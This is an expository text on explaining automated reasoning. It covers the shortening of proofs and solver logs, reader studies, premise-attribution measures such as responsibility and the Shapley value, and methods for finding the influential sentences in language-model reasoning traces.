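The first two abstractions greatly shorten the explanation of a blizzard prediction for Alaska. The unabridged text gives four forecasts, for cold ground, humidity, wind and snow, and restates each one immediately. It then joins two of them, then three, then all four, before it predicts a blizzard. The shortened explanation is one sentence listing the four forecasts, and it also omits the rule that these conditions together make a blizzard likely.

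When the explainer removes a statement from the middle of a graph, it connects the statements on either side. If it removed i from the drone's proof, v and b would lead directly to w. The text would be "vibration is high, the balance score is low and the drone is flying, so land", which is faithful to the record but incomplete. Removing a premise is riskier. Without b, the text would be "vibration is high and the drone is flying, so land", which makes vibration look sufficient when R1 also needed the balance score. Background facts are premises, so *Filter Knowledge* carries this risk whenever the reader doesn't know the facts it removed.

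### Turning a solver's log into an explanation

Constraint solvers produce logs that need much heavier editing. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of requirements, such as the rules of a timetable, and reports if no solution exists. Some solvers also log a proof that no solution exists so that another program can check it. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, convert such logs into explanations for people. Each step uses a few of the user's own constraints, together with facts from earlier steps, to reach a simple new fact, such as that a certain cell in a Sudoku must be a 4.

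The log is a list of steps, each with a result and the reasons for it. Under the main editing rule, the program deletes any step whose result would mean nothing to the user and replaces that result with the deleted step's reasons wherever a later step relied on it. In the drone's log, deleting the step that produced i would change the reasons for w from {i, f} to {v, b, f}.

The basic conversion runs in this order:

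1. Delete steps about auxiliary variables, which the modelling software added and the user has never seen.
2. Replace each of the solver's internal constraints with the user's constraint that it came from. For example, "x and y differ" becomes "x, y and z are all different".
3. Trim steps whose results no later step needs.
4. Delete steps whose result concerns more than one variable, such as "x is not 1 or y is not 1".
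5. Merge steps that have the same reasons.

Each deletion shortens the explanation but gives some later step more reasons. If no step in the log had a suitable result, the rules would delete everything except one very large step from the constraints to the contradiction. To counter this, the program can go through the steps from last to first and find a minimal set of reasons for each result. Local minimisation chooses only from the reasons already listed for that step, while global minimisation can choose from all the user's constraints and anything derived earlier in the proof.

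Bleukx and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 unsolvable Sudokus, 100 scheduling problems with impossible deadlines and 102 example models with deliberately added errors, such as a reversed comparison. They compared the conversion with the best earlier method, which builds an explanation one step at a time without a log. Each cell of the table gives the average number of steps, then the average number of user constraints in an explanation's hardest step.

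| Method | Scheduling | Sudoku | Models with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming only | 24.3 / 2.7 | 85.9 / 7.5 | 11.5 / 3.5 |
| Trimming, then local minimisation | 2.5 / 1.0 | 82.0 / 4.2 | 8.6 / 2.1 |
| Trimming, then global minimisation | 2.2 / 1.0 | 62.6 / 3.4 | 8.6 / 2.0 |
| Earlier method | 2.1 / 1.0 | 37.2 / 1.2 | 7.3 / 1.4 |

The last column covers the 73 models that every method finished. The earlier method ran out of memory or exceeded its one-hour limit on the other 29. Trimming alone was about 100 times faster than the earlier method on the Sudoku and scheduling problems, and the slowest variant was at least 10 times faster on every benchmark. Minimisation improves the explanations, but the Sudoku results are still much worse than the earlier method's. A few bad cases account for much of the gap in step difficulty. With global minimisation, more than half the Sudoku explanations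 needed at most one constraint in any step.

The fastest variant also stays closest to the solver's run. Local minimisation can drop a reason that the solver used but did not need, like the vibration reading in the R4 example. Global minimisation can also substitute constraints that the solver never used for that result. In one of Bleukx and colleagues' small Sudokus, it derives the same 4 from different rows and columns. This is harmless for a user who wants to know why a puzzle has no solution, but an engineer investigating the solver would be reading steps that the solver never took.

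### What readers prefer

The number of steps and constraints in a proof is only a guess at what helps a reader. Borgwardt's talk summarises a 2022 study by Christian Alrabbaa and others that compared proof formats. Participants preferred shorter, tree-shaped and interactive proofs, though preferences varied from person to person. Scores on a short reasoning test predicted how well people worked with the proofs. The talk does not give a sample size, so it is hard to judge how reliable these findings are.

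*Evee*, a set of plug-ins for an ontology editor, can generate both detailed proofs and the elimination proofs produced by forgetting. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes interviews about Evee with 10 people who often work with description logics, the family of logics behind many ontologies. In one comparison, six found the elimination proof easier to understand, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. This is only weak evidence that skipping steps helps, because the group was small, and it doesn't apply to newcomers, since everyone interviewed was used to the notation.

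Blom and colleagues ran a larger study with members of the public. They recruited 123 people online and analysed responses from 111, excluding those who gave nonsensical answers or worked too fast or too slowly. Each participant saw six predictions about weather or illegal activity at sea, each with a shorter and a longer explanation in English. Participants rated both explanations from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I understand why the prediction has been made" and "the explanation is complete". The table shows average ratings, with the shorter explanation first.

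| What the shorter explanation left out | Understanding | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements and "and" steps | 5.73 / 5.84 | 5.35 / 5.89 |
| Background facts | 6.00 / 6.23 | 5.80 / 6.09 |
| Connecting rules | 5.35 / 5.97 | 5.12 / 5.94 |
| Connecting rules and background facts | 5.34 / 6.44 | 4.90 / 6.39 |

In the last three rows, both explanations omit the restatements. Readers generally preferred more detail, but the kind of detail mattered. About 65% of those who compared the repetitive version with the flattened one said the repetitive one had no helpful extra information. Background facts made little difference when the rules were included, and some readers found facts such as 35 degrees being more than 24 too obvious to mention. Removing the rules did more harm than removing background facts. One participant called a fog explanation without rules "disjointed" because nothing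 connected the weather conditions to the fog.

Five industry experts with a defence background rated the maritime examples and mostly agreed. One found the rule defining "illegal fishing activities" helpful because the technical definition is not at all obvious and "needn't involve any actual fish". TEIRESIAS would probably have dropped such a definition as common knowledge.

The ratings measure only what people liked, and nobody had to use an explanation to make a decision. Each type of comparison used only two scenarios, so their topics could account for some of the differences in ratings. The explanations that kept the rules also put them in footnotes, so readers may have valued having the general statements separated from the details as much as the information in the rules.

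These results are compatible with the preference for shorter proofs, because people who compare formal proofs can already see how the steps connect, while a short English explanation may omit those connections. The drone explanation should probably leave out any restatement of the sensor readings and keep R1, since a pilot may not know that high vibration with a low balance score means imbalance. An engineer who wrote R1 would not need it. *Evonne* (2022), a program for displaying proofs, lets the reader make some of these choices by hiding the sub-proof under any statement or listing terms that need no explanation.

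## Weighing how much each premise contributed

A pilot with time to read one line will see only one of the grounds for a warning, so someone has to decide which ground mattered most. Minimal premise sets and short proofs list premises without ranking them. A ranking needs a measure of how much each premise or step contributed to the conclusion. Several such measures exist, and they give different results even for the drone's four facts.

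### Removing one premise at a time

The simplest measure gives a premise 1 if the conclusion disappears without it and 0 if the conclusion still follows. With the three rules held fixed, f scores 1 and v, b and h all score 0. The drone being in the air (f) triggers nothing by itself, but treating these scores as contributions would attribute the whole warning to it.

Overdetermination causes this result. Either the hot battery or the imbalance is enough to support the conclusion, so removing just one changes nothing and both look irrelevant. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, describe the same problem in an election won 11–0. No single vote changed the outcome, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped the winner.

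### Responsibility

They count how many other votes would have to change before the outcome depended on a given vote. If that number is k, the vote's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a sixth switch could reverse the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner has a responsibility of 1. A factor has a responsibility of 0 if no such changes could make it decisive.

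*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues, 2010) adapted the measure to databases, where the changes are deletions of other facts. In the drone example, deleting v leaves the warning dependent on h, so h scores 1/2. Deleting h leaves the warning dependent on both v and b, so v and b also score 1/2 each. The warning depends on f without any deletions, so f scores 1.

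Meliou and colleagues show how such scores can help explain a surprising answer. A user asks a film database for the genres of films directed by "Burton", expecting Tim Burton's fantasy and horror, but the list includes musicals. The film *Sweeney Todd* and three directors called Burton have the highest responsibility, 0.33. From this, the user learns that Tim Burton did make a musical and that the query was ambiguous. Individual musicals by Humphrey Burton, such as *Manon Lescaut*, score only 0.20, which makes sense because the shared surname explains more than any one of those films.

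But responsibility ignores how many other facts a fact must combine with to produce the conclusion. In flight, a hot battery (h) is enough for a warning, while high vibration (v) also requires a low balance score, yet both have a responsibility of 1/2.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value accounts for that difference. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members, and *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) applied it to database facts. If the facts are added one at a time, the fact that first makes the warning derivable gets the credit. A fact's Shapley value is the share of all possible orderings in which it gets the credit.

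The drone's four facts have 24 orderings:

| Fact | When its arrival completes the warning | Orderings | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | After h, or after both v and b | 14 | 7/12 |
| h | After f, unless v and b have both arrived | 6 | 1/4 |
| v | After f and b, but before h | 2 | 1/12 |
| b | After f and v, but before h | 2 | 1/12 |

The 14 orderings for f are the 6 in which it comes last, the 6 in which it comes third, and the 2 that begin with h and then f. A program can group the orderings by the set S of facts that come before the fact in question. With n facts in total, each set S accounts for |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orderings. The fact's Shapley value is the sum of these shares over every S that yields the conclusion only once the fact is added. For f, those sets are {h}, the three pairs drawn from v, b and h, and the set of all three, so its Shapley value is (2 + 3 ×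 2 + 6)/24 = 14/24.

The three measures disagree because they treat the backup ground differently. Removal leaves the backup in place, responsibility counts the fewest deletions needed to disable it, and the Shapley value averages over orderings in which the backup may or may not already be present. Without the hot battery, there would be no backup, and all three measures would rank v, b and f equally.

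Researchers often defend the Shapley value as the only measure that satisfies a short list of axioms. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025), in *Shapley Revisited*, argue that this defence fails for yes-or-no conclusions. One axiom concerns the sum of two games, but the sum of two true conclusions would be 2, which is not a truth value. Another requires the scores to add up to the total, so they always sum to 1 and every relevant new fact changes them. Suppose the drone's battery charge is also low, and a new rule gives a warning for low charge in flight. The Shapley value of vibration falls from 1/12 to 1/30, although the argument from vibration and balance is as good as before. A lower share is reasonable if another ground now shares the credit, but a pilot who compared the two reports might think the evidence of vibration had weakened.

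Bienvenu and colleagues propose adding up scores from the minimal premise sets instead. In the simplest version, each premise in a set of n gets 1/n. For the drone, h gets 1/2 from {h, f}, v and b each get 1/3 from {v, b, f}, and f gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 from the two sets together. Adding the low charge raises f to 4/3 and leaves the scores of h, v and b unchanged.

This ranking matches the Shapley ranking for the drone, but the two can differ. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025), by the same researchers, gives an example about a recipe for sole. Three minimal sets of facts are each enough to show that the dish is fish-based: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {3, 6, 7}. Fact 1 has a higher Shapley value than fact 3 (about 0.24 against 0.21), but a lower sum over minimal sets (1/2 against 2/3). Both measures satisfy the properties that Bienvenu and colleagues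 consider desirable, such as giving more credit, other things being equal, to facts in smaller sets and to facts in more sets. Whoever writes the summary still has to decide whether belonging to a small set or to several sets matters more.

The writer also has to decide which facts to assign credit to. The fact that the drone is in flight ranks highest under every measure so far, but a pilot flying the drone already knows it is in flight. Livshits and colleagues allow an analyst to treat such facts as given. With f taken as given, h has a Shapley value of 2/3, and v and b have 1/6 each.

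### What the recorded run relied on

All of these measures except removal give credit to the hot battery, which the monitor never used. If the Shapley calculation is limited to the logged steps, the warning becomes derivable only once v, b and f have all been added. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orderings, so each gets 1/3 and the hot battery, h, gets 0.

| Measure | f | h | v | b |
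|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, all rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility, all rules | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, all rules | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Shapley value, logged steps only | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

An engineer can use removal to find which single change would stop the warning. Responsibility shows how many other grounds would have to be removed before a given fact became decisive. The Shapley value with all rules shows how strongly each fact supports the warning when any of the others might be missing. Only the last row describes what the monitor did, so a summary that must be faithful to the record should use that row.

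Chockler and Halpern draw a similar distinction using an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model includes only the two throws, each child's responsibility is 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's responsibility drops to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, or stays at 1/2 if the analyst excludes cases in which Billy's accurate throw misses. The hot battery is like Billy's rock because it would have been enough, but another cause took effect first.

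Restricting the calculation to the log also keeps premises that the system used but didn't need. If the monitor had applied the earlier rule R4, which derives the warning from v, h and f, the vibration reading would get 1/3 instead of being left out of the explanation. But a single derivation gives every premise the same score. In a logged proof with 40 premises, each gets 1/40, so the scores show which premises belong in the explanation but not which to mention first. That order has to be decided another way, such as by considering what the reader already knows.

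### Weighing steps

The same measures work for inference steps if we hold the facts fixed and divide the credit among the steps. In the drone example, R3 is enough by itself, and R1 and R2 are enough together, so removing any one step doesn't change the conclusion. The Shapley value is 2/3 for R3 and 1/6 each for R1 and R2, but in the logged run it is 0 for R3 and 1/2 each for R1 and R2.

Livshits and colleagues give an example of routes through a network, where each link resembles an inference step from one statement to the next. Three routes lead from a to b, with one, two and three links. Responsibility gives every link 1/3, while the Shapley value gives the direct link 35/60, each link on the two-link route 8/60 and each link on the three-link route 3/60. The Shapley values fit the intuition that a link is less useful if it needs several others.

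Sometimes every route to the conclusion passes through the same step. Suppose R2 and R3 conclude that the drone is in danger instead of producing a warning, and a final rule, R5, turns danger into a warning. Without R5 there is no warning, no matter how many grounds for danger there are. R5 therefore scores 1 on removal and on responsibility, and its Shapley value among the steps is 7/12, the same as f's among the facts. The removal test finds every such step. For a language model's written reasoning, the comparable test involves resampling the text after a sentence.

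A step that every route to the conclusion depends on may still explain very little. For example, the explanation "The drone is in danger, so land" includes the highest-scoring step but omits both the imbalance and the battery.

Scoring premises and intermediate results together can also mislead. The imbalance i already includes the contributions of v and b, so a chart showing all three would count the same support twice. It is clearer to score premises and intermediate results in separate calculations.

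### The cost of exact scores

Removal takes one test per premise, but the other measures can take far more computation. Meliou and colleagues studied how hard it is to compute responsibility for conjunctive queries, which retrieve facts that meet several conditions at once. If a query uses each table only once, its form determines whether computing the scores takes polynomial time or is NP-hard.

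Calculating a fact's Shapley value directly requires considering every set of the other facts. There are 8 such sets for one of the drone's facts, but more than 500 billion for one fact out of 40. Livshits and colleagues found which conjunctive queries allow a shortcut, again assuming that each table appears once. For example, the query "Is some faulty sensor mounted on some motor?" has two unknowns, the sensor and the motor. The sensor appears in both conditions (being faulty and being mounted), and the motor appears only in the second. Because every condition on the motor is also a condition on the sensor, a program can compute the scores in polynomial time by counting how many sets of facts of each size satisfy the query.

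If the query is instead "Is some faulty sensor mounted on some overheating motor?", the sensor and the motor each have their own condition, and a third condition links them. This overlap makes the problem as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The scores from minimal premise sets are still easy to compute, because every minimal set has exactly three facts and a program can list them all.

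Knowledge bases make the exact calculation harder. *Shapley Value Computation in Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2024) shows that it becomes this hard as soon as the ontology's own axioms receive scores, or the logic allows rules that combine conditions with "and", as R1 does. It stays tractable for single-condition queries over common versions of DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages. In these versions, one fact is always enough to produce such an answer, so if any one of k facts would do, each gets a score of 1/k. Scores based on minimal sets also become hard to compute when rules can chain without limit, for example when anything connected to a failing part counts as failing.

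Exact scores can still be computed in practice despite these worst cases. In *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering*, Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2025) saved time by calculating one score for facts that play identical roles, such as v and b, and by computing all the scores in a single backward pass. Their program finished 99.89% of its Shapley calculations on a film database within an hour each, and 91.52% on a business benchmark. The failures on the business benchmark were spread across many queries, so the program handled every answer for only 58% of the queries.

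A program can avoid the exact calculation by sampling random orderings and counting how often a fact completes the conclusion. By the standard bound that Livshits and colleagues use, about 18,500 orderings put the estimate for one fact within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, however many facts there are. This is accurate enough to distinguish f from h. But in a large knowledge base, many relevant facts may score below 0.01, and the estimate could not distinguish them from irrelevant ones.

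The Banzhaf value reduces computation in a different way, by counting all sets equally instead of weighting them by orderings. In the drone example, it is 5/8 for f, 3/8 for h, and 1/8 each for v and b. Abramovich and colleagues report that it is usually faster to compute and tends to rank facts in the same order. The scores don't add up to 1, so a summary should not present them as percentages of the credit.

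### Weight of evidence

The measures so far assume that a set of premises either establishes the conclusion or doesn't. Often the evidence only makes a conclusion more or less likely, and some of it points the other way. Weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised, handles both cases. For a hypothesis D and a piece of evidence e, it is

log₂ [P(e | D) / P(e | not D)].

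The fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The weight is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a weight of 0, and evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) recommends the measure for explanations partly because the weights can be added, so the log of the final odds is the log of the prior odds plus the weight of the evidence.

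Suppose a mechanic wants to know whether a rotor is damaged. Before any readings, the odds of damage are 1 to 4. High vibration is 8 times as likely with a damaged rotor as with an undamaged one, and a low balance score is twice as likely. The motor is drawing a normal current, which is half as likely with a damaged rotor.

| Item | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1/4 | −2 |
| High vibration | 8 | +3 |
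| Low balance score | 2 | +1 |
| Normal motor current | 1/2 | −1 |
| Final odds | 2 | +1 |

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favour of damage, a probability of about 67%. If the summary left out the motor current, a mechanic would get 4 to 1, or 80%. A mechanic who replaces rotors above 75% would then replace this one unnecessarily, even though every statement in the summary was true. Leaving out the prior odds would mislead the mechanic even more, because the three readings alone give odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%.

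A premise's weight also depends on exactly which hypotheses are compared. Vibration might strongly favour a damaged rotor over no fault, but not distinguish it from a loose motor mount. *The ultimate issue error in scientific inference* (2024) gives a legal example in which a likelihood ratio for a fingerprint bears on whether the accused left the print, not directly on guilt. Similarly, evidence that adds 3 bits of support for a damaged rotor does not add the same 3 bits of support for landing.

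The addition in the table works only if the readings are independent once we know whether the rotor is damaged. Suppose the drone calculates its balance score from the vibration sensor, so that the score adds nothing once the vibration reading is known. The two readings together are then worth 3 bits, instead of the 4 we get by counting some of the evidence twice, and the final odds are even.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out a remedy: weigh each item given the items before it. The total is then correct, but the individual weights depend on the order. If vibration comes first, it gets 3 bits and balance gets 0, but if balance comes first, it keeps its 1 bit and vibration gets the other 2. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives 2.5 bits for vibration and 0.5 for balance. A writer could instead report 3 bits for the two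 readings together.

### Arguments from Bayesian networks

Deciding which evidence to report together is harder when the evidence passes through many connected variables. A Bayesian network represents these variables as a graph, with arrows for direct dependence and a table of probabilities for each variable. It can combine dependent evidence correctly, but it outputs a probability without an explanation of how each observation affected it.

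*Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (Sevilla, 2021) extracts that account as a list of arguments. Each argument describes how some of the evidence affects the outcome through the network, and is scored for strength. The method tests whether arguments are approximately independent, and the strengths of those it extracts together approximate the final odds. For the dependent readings above, an explainer built on this idea would present vibration and balance as one argument for damage, worth 3 bits, and the motor current as a separate argument against it. Sevilla noted that networks with more than 100 variables would need more efficient algorithms.

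Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, later turned the arguments into text, with the strongest first, and tested the explanations in the medical domain. Users rated these explanations significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning than those from an existing method. However, a reader can find an explanation useful and still misjudge the odds, especially if the approximation is poor for that case. An explainer could guard against this by showing the network's exact probability beside the arguments, and any gap between it and the odds their strengths imply.

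## Finding the influential steps in a language model's reasoning

The drone monitor's log lists each step with its rule and premises. A language model's reasoning trace is prose, often hundreds of sentences long, containing restatements of the question, ideas that are sometimes dropped, and expressions of doubt. The trace doesn't mark which earlier sentences a new one depends on, so some researchers read the text and draw its argument as a graph, while others change or cut the trace and measure the effect on the answer.

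### Drawing the text as a graph

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns a trace into a graph without cycles. Each node is a sentence, or part of a sentence if the sentence serves two functions. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a reasoning node and a planning node. The model's text has eight node types: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. Fourteen edge types describe how a node relates to earlier ones. An "infer" edge runs from a premise to its result, a "verify" edge from a statement to a plan to check it, and an "attack" edge from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

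Suppose a language model is reasoning about the drone and writes: "Vibration is high and the balance score is low, so the drone is out of balance. Let me check the score again. Yes, it is low. The drone is flying, so it should land." A proof graph would record only the inferences. ReasoningFlow also records that the second sentence starts a check of the first, and that the third confirms the balance score.

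Four of the paper's authors annotated 31 traces (about 2,100 steps) by hand, with two people working separately on each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for edges. These values are high, but the annotators had designed the scheme themselves and all worked from one person's division of the text into nodes.

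Language models then annotated 1,260 traces, containing nearly 248,000 steps, from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating topics. On the hand-annotated traces, the best automatic annotators had an F1 score of 0.865 for node types and 0.646 for edges. (F1 combines the share of an annotator's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds.) The edges, which show which steps support the answer, are therefore less reliable than the node types.

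### Errors that lead nowhere

Once the edges are in place, a program can follow them from each step to check whether that step leads to a conclusion. Lee and colleagues had a language model mark the incorrect steps in the mathematics and science traces, then followed the edges from those steps. On average across three models trained to reason at length, 79.6% of the errors led to no conclusion, 6.0% fed into a correct final answer, and 14.4% fed into an incorrect one. The table gives the results for the science questions. The last two models in the table were not trained to write long reasoning traces.

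| Model | Errors | No conclusion | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

The researchers read 30 of the unused errors. In 12 cases the model had switched to a different strategy, in 10 it had noticed the mistake and corrected it, and in three the annotation had missed an edge. The error labels are less reliable. Of 153 steps that the judge marked as wrong in a separate check, 30 were not errors. When a different model annotated DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the unused share stayed at about 90%, but the share that fed into incorrect answers fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The main finding therefore looks reliable for models of this type, but the smaller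 percentages could easily be far off.

The most conspicuous mistake in a trace is therefore probably not used in the final argument, so a summariser can drop it, just as a proof editor trims steps that no later step needs. But an edge shows only that the text presents one statement as support for another. Finding out whether the answer would have changed without the supporting statement takes an experiment.

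### Forcing an early answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, ran several such experiments, mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. They chose 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. They ignored everything after the model had settled on an answer, meaning that it gave the same one in more than 98% of fresh attempts.

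The simplest experiment stops the model after a sentence and adds words that make it state its final answer immediately. Repeating this 100 times gives a distribution of answers for that point in the trace. A sentence scores highly if the distribution just after it differs greatly from the one just before. Calculations scored highest on this measure.

Earlier researchers had used the same technique, but it can miss sentences that set up a later result. For example, if the right answer depends on a calculation that the model always does near the end of its trace, answers forced before that calculation will be wrong. The technique then assigns all the influence to the calculation and none to the sentence that led the model to attempt it.

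### Resampling a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a trace to a final answer, and because the model chooses its words partly at random, two rollouts from the same point can end differently. To score a sentence S, they did the following:

1. Keep the trace up to and including S, and generate 100 rollouts.
2. Cut the trace just before S and generate 100 more. Each of these begins with some replacement sentence T.
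3. Discard the rollouts in which T means much the same as S.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

For the third step, a separate program converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists by cosine similarity. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to S is below 0.8, which was the median in the data. The fourth step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

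D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a, and a logarithm to base 2 gives a result in bits. If A is the final answer when the model keeps S and A′ is the final answer when it writes T instead, the counterfactual importance of S is

D( p(A′ | T differs from S) ‖ p(A) ).

As an example, suppose a language model gets the drone's readings, this time with a normal battery, and writes "Let me compare the vibration with the balance score." The rollouts come out as follows:

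| Rollouts | Number | End in a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sentence | 100 | 90 |
| Replace it with a similar one | 60 | 54 |
| Replace it with a different one | 40 | 20 |

With a different sentence, the model gives a warning half the time. The importance of the original sentence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. Without the filter, all 100 replacements would count, 74 of them would end in a warning, and the score would be only 0.15 bits. The 60 similar replacements would lower the score because they repeat the original step in different words.

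The filter leaves few rollouts to score when the model almost always writes the same thing. If only four replacements differ from the original, the score depends on four rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable below about 10.

Overdetermination is as much a problem here as in the removal test for premises. If the battery were hot, nearly every rollout might end in a warning, and the sentence about balance would score close to zero. Bogdan and colleagues say their analysis needs refinement to handle such cases.

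### Which sentences matter most

Plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, scored highest on counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower. Once a model has decided to convert a number to decimal, the arithmetic is largely fixed, so a rollout that loses one line of it will usually contain an equivalent line. But a forced answer can't be right until the arithmetic is there, which is why the two measures give different results.

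Which step is most important depends on how importance is measured, even for one trace and one answer. Selecting steps by forced answers will produce a summary made up mostly of calculations, which a reader needs to check the answer. If steps are selected by counterfactual importance instead, the summary will mostly contain decisions about what to try, which a reader needs to understand why this run succeeded and another failed. Either summary can be faithful to the record.

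The pattern held for a second model, with 8 billion parameters, on the same problems, but it may not hold for other subjects. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to 18 ambiguous criminal cases invented for a five-day project. The sentences that most affected the verdict mostly recalled facts. The researchers suggest that a legal judgement depends more on gathering facts than on choosing a method. This is plausible, but the project was too small to establish it.

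### What attention patterns add

Resampling takes a lot of compute. A trace of 144 sentences with 100 rollouts per sentence requires 14,400 rollouts, many of them thousands of words long. Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods based on the model's internal computations.

A language model draws on earlier text through attention heads, components that give each earlier word a weight when the model computes the next one. Most heads spread their weight widely, but some, which the paper calls receiver heads, concentrate it on a few sentences and continue to do so much later in the trace. To find these heads, the researchers averaged the weights over pairs of sentences at least four apart and calculated each head's kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far higher than the rest. The 16 most concentrated heads tended to give high weight to the same sentences, mainly plans,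 expressions of uncertainty and checks.

These heads have some effect on performance. On 32 problems, the model's accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when the researchers switched off the 512 most concentrated of its 1,920 heads, and to 37% when they switched off other heads in the same layers. When they switched off 256 heads instead, the two results were closer (49% and 53%).

Attention weights alone don't show that a sentence had any effect. Attention suppression tests this directly by preventing all later text from attending to one sentence and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in each later sentence change. It can separate direct effects from those that pass through other sentences. But models don't normally process reasoning with a sentence blocked out, so part of the change may be a reaction to the unusual input.

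Bogdan and colleagues compared these methods with a version of resampling that scores a sentence's effect on later sentences. In one trace, the plan to count the 4s among a book's page numbers raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39. The table shows how well the methods agreed, measured by rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two methods put items in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

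| Methods compared | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Receiver heads and attention suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |

Attention suppression correlated positively with resampling in 19 of the 20 traces. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, because the methods capture different aspects of influence and resampling is noisy. But the agreement is low for choosing the contents of a summary. A correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, so the top sentence under one method could rank almost anywhere under another. These correlations also concern effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. In the legal cases, attention and resampling importance had a similarly weak correlation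 of 0.23. JeaniceK and colleagues saw little overlap between the sentences they identified with different methods, although they had used different models for different methods.

### Counting the bits of a hexadecimal number

One trace from *Thought Anchors* shows what each method contributes. The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero isn't counted.

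The model first makes the tempting mistake. By sentence 8 it has multiplied five by four, and in sentence 11 it concludes that the answer is 20. In sentence 12 it writes that it should make sure, and in sentence 13 it proposes converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits that requires. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 2¹⁹ = 524,288, so the number has 19 bits. The model reaches this result in sentence 41, identifies the conflict with 20, repeats the arithmetic and eventually suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count.

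When the researchers resampled from each point, the chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The paper lists five replacements the model wrote for sentence 13. The two that set out to convert the whole number led to the correct answer, while the other three, such as one that began converting the first digit to binary, led to a wrong one. Forcing an answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model had only proposed the conversion and still had no better answer.

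Receiver heads divided the trace into blocks, such as setting up the decimal conversion, carrying it out and finding the number of bits. Suppressing attention revealed links between distant sentences. The decision in sentence 12 to check the answer of 20 affects the statement in sentence 43 that the new result is 19, which in turn affects the question in sentence 65 of why the two differ. The decimal result in sentence 32 is similarly linked to the later decision to check it and to the confirmation that it was right.

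A summary for somebody checking the answer could be "66666 in base 16 is 419,430, which is between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it has 19 bits." It would leave out sentence 13, the model's decision to try a different method, because that isn't part of the proof. A summary for somebody studying the model's reliability should start with that decision.

### Ideas that come back

A model often restates an idea after a researcher removes it. If a researcher deletes the sentence "The drone is out of balance" from the drone trace, the model may write it again two sentences later, and the original will seem to have had no effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample until the idea no longer reappears. The number of attempts this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which nothing similar appears later.

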